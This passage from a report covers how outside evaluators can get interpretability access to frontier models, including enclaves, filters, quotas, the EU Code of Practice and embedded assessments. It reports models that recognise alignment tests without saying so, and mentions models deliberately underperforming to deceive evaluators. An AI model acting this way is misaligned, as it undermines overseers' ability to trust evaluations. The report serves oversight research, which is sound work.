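Code that runs beside the weights could also be run on training checkpoints, which show when a model came to recognize alignment tests. Anthropic compared SAE features between several versions of Opus 4.6 from later in its training and found nothing particularly concerning. The same comparison for Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown a large increase in this recognition, which researchers could not have found with access to only the finished model.

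The problem remains in newer models. Anthropic writes in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model has significant rates of evaluation awareness and does not always put this awareness into words.

### Why owners restrict access

In research funded by Google, Hurel and colleagues held workshops with evaluators, AI companies and security specialists, and sorted the risks of outside access into seven categories. An outsider might steal the model, reconstruct its abilities, tamper with it or get around its safeguards. Someone might also expose secrets by accident, steal an evaluator's login, or keep access after the evaluation ends.

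Two of these concerns apply especially to interpretability, because activations and gradients can reveal parts of the weights and expose trade secrets such as the number of layers or experts. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) note in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that even the size of a model's weights or serving code can be highly sensitive.

Evaluators also have reason to keep their test questions secret. If a company sees the questions, they can end up in its training data, even by accident, and later scores would be too high. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of 31 models.

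### Quotas and filters

A quota or a filter can make a model's weights much harder to copy. A square weight matrix in a model of width 8,192 has about 67 million entries. As a rough estimate, collecting that many numbers takes 8,192 requests if each returns a whole activation vector, but 67 million if each returns a single score. A limit of a few thousand scores therefore makes it practically impossible to copy the weights this way.

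Trade secrets are harder to protect because they can be very short. The number of layers, for example, fits into one byte, and a researcher could learn it from the list of hook points. To hide it, the owner could label the hook points by approximate depth, such as "two-thirds of the way through", which would be enough for most probes but not for tracing a circuit.

Filters also work better for some methods than for others. A probe score or a patching effect is a single number, which an owner can easily approve in advance. A verbaliser's description is free text that could contain parts of a hidden system prompt or other confidential material, so someone would have to check it. A reader can learn a good deal about a model's internal structure from the numbers in an attribution graph.

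*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* combines these safeguards in one design. A protected machine holds the model, a standard interface gives evaluators analytical results but no raw parameters, and a controlled output channel limits how much information can leave. According to the paper, the protected hardware is ready for production, but the evaluator interface still needs building and testing. An earlier paper, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025), examined the threats to such evaluations and possible safeguards.

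### Enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected environment on a processor. The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory so that the company running the computer can't read it. It also produces a signed report of the software inside. An owner and an evaluator who don't fully trust each other can use an enclave in the following way:

1. One of them starts the enclave, which computes a fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads.
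2. The chip signs these fingerprints with a key that traces back to its manufacturer.
3. Both sides compare the fingerprints with those of the software they agreed on.
4. The owner sends the weights and the evaluator sends the test, both encrypted.
5. Both approve the code. The enclave runs it, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

The users still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that it doesn't cooperate with the cloud company against them. They also have to trust the software, because an enclave guarantees which program runs, but a flaw in that program could still leak the weights.

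#### A private test on a closed model

In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot in which outsiders tested a closed model in an enclave without showing the company their questions. According to Trask and colleagues, Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and AVERI supplied prompts that no model had processed, from a benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. Everything ran on one NVIDIA H100 GPU. AVERI's staff then decrypted the model's answers and graded them. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with its own prompts.

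The pilot protected both sides' secrets less completely than the design allows. Outsiders couldn't inspect the proprietary parts of Gemini's software, a limit AVERI accepted. They also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its fingerprint. Google owned the model, ran the cloud and verified the enclave's signed report, so the evaluators had to trust Google a good deal.

Trask and colleagues cite NVIDIA's figure of less than 5% for the computing overhead. They found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing. For interpretability, the main limit is that this test used only the model's answers. An enclave can protect activations in the same way, but the software inside must be able to capture them.

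#### Reading activations in an enclave

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, tested this with GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters. Its system is meant to support reading activations, steering, analyzing expert routing and computing gradients for inputs. The test ran on eight H200 GPUs with the vLLM-Lens plug-in. McCann-Sayles and Verma of Tinfoil, which provided the enclave platform, report that the enclave added 33% to 38% to the running time.

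Most of this overhead arises because the plug-in's Python hooks don't work with recorded GPU operations, so the plug-in turns recording off. The processor then has to send hundreds of separate instructions per token instead of one. An enclave encrypts the link between the processor and the GPU, which slows each exchange.

| Setup | Enclave off | Enclave on | Added by the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
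| vLLM with recorded operations | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| vLLM without recorded operations | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| vLLM-Lens, without recorded operations | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

Turning off the recording produced nearly the whole effect without the plug-in. McCann-Sayles and Verma give separate percentages for GLM-5.1 (6.7% with recorded operations and 33.4% with the plug-in), so the times in the table seem to come from a different model.

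The headline figure compares the plug-in inside an enclave with the plug-in outside one. The total slowdown relative to normal serving is much larger. Outside an enclave, the plug-in's setup takes 3.5 times as long as vLLM with recorded operations, and inside one it takes 4.9 times as long. This is acceptable for an audit of a few thousand prompts but too slow for monitoring live traffic.

Better software could avoid much of the overhead. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning off the recording only for the layers under study. Hooks that work during a replay, such as those in DMI-Lib, should help even more, though every exported activation would still have to cross the encrypted link.

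Anyone can download GLM-5.1, so the test had no secret weights to protect. It shows that reading activations from a very large model in an enclave is practical, but it doesn't show how well the setup would withstand an evaluator who tried to extract the weights.

### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can meet the EU AI Act's requirements for the most capable models. According to Hurel and colleagues, companies that sign it commit to give independent outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Where appropriate, this includes access to internal components and to versions of the model without safeguards. Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't specify which access is appropriate.

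The Code is more specific about a company's own evaluators. According to an appendix cited by Apollo Research, adequate access for these evaluators includes the model's reasoning and, as appropriate, its activations, gradients and logits. Another appendix requires evaluators to minimise the risk that a model deceives them during a test, for example by deliberately underperforming.

Apollo Research and AVERI want outsiders to have the same access as a company's own evaluators, unless the company can show that this is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well. They ask for activations and steerable endpoints, as well as the model's full reasoning, the ability to fine-tune it, and versions with fewer safeguards. They suggest that governments write this into guidelines on what counts as state-of-the-art access under the Code.

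The argument is strong for models like Mythos Preview, since the company itself needed activations to find most of the recognition. But outsiders could not have repeated the 6.5% measurement with activations alone, because they would also have needed the verbaliser. Equal access therefore has to include the company's tools as well as its data.

### What outsiders had in late 2026

Researchers who work on open-weight models have nearly everything in the tables. They can download a model or, if they lack the hardware to run it, use a research server such as NDIF. The restrictions mainly affect research on closed models.

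*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) described black-box access as typical of outside evaluations. It also defined two safeguards for deeper access: a clean room, which is an isolated environment for examining sensitive information, and a clean team, which is a group of people who may see that information but have no part in their organisation's competitive decisions. By the end of 2026, several companies had begun to let outsiders see more than a model's answers.

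OpenAI says that METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that evaluate AI models, have used its models' reasoning traces since GPT-5. The traces let them see when a model writes that it is being tested, but not when it recognises a test without mentioning it.

METR also spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It reviewed internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees, but it didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Because the review was about the pace of research, it provides little evidence of what an outsider could do with a Claude model's activations.

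METR's reviews of Anthropic show how a filter works when people operate it. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It could also publish its main conclusions freely, including one that differed from Anthropic's. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 2026 were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers can learn METR's judgement but can't check most of the evidence behind it.

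The arrangement most relevant to interpretability began at OpenAI on November 16. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. The assessors work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. The arrangement's rules cover disputes, conflicts of interest, and waiting periods before publication.

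On-site work can allow the same methods as running code beside the weights, with less delay between experiments. As an interpretability company, Goodfire is the assessor best placed to check whether OpenAI's models recognise tests without saying so. To use Anthropic's method, it would need activations from staged and real conversations. It would also need either a verbaliser that OpenAI had already trained or access to the weights to train its own.
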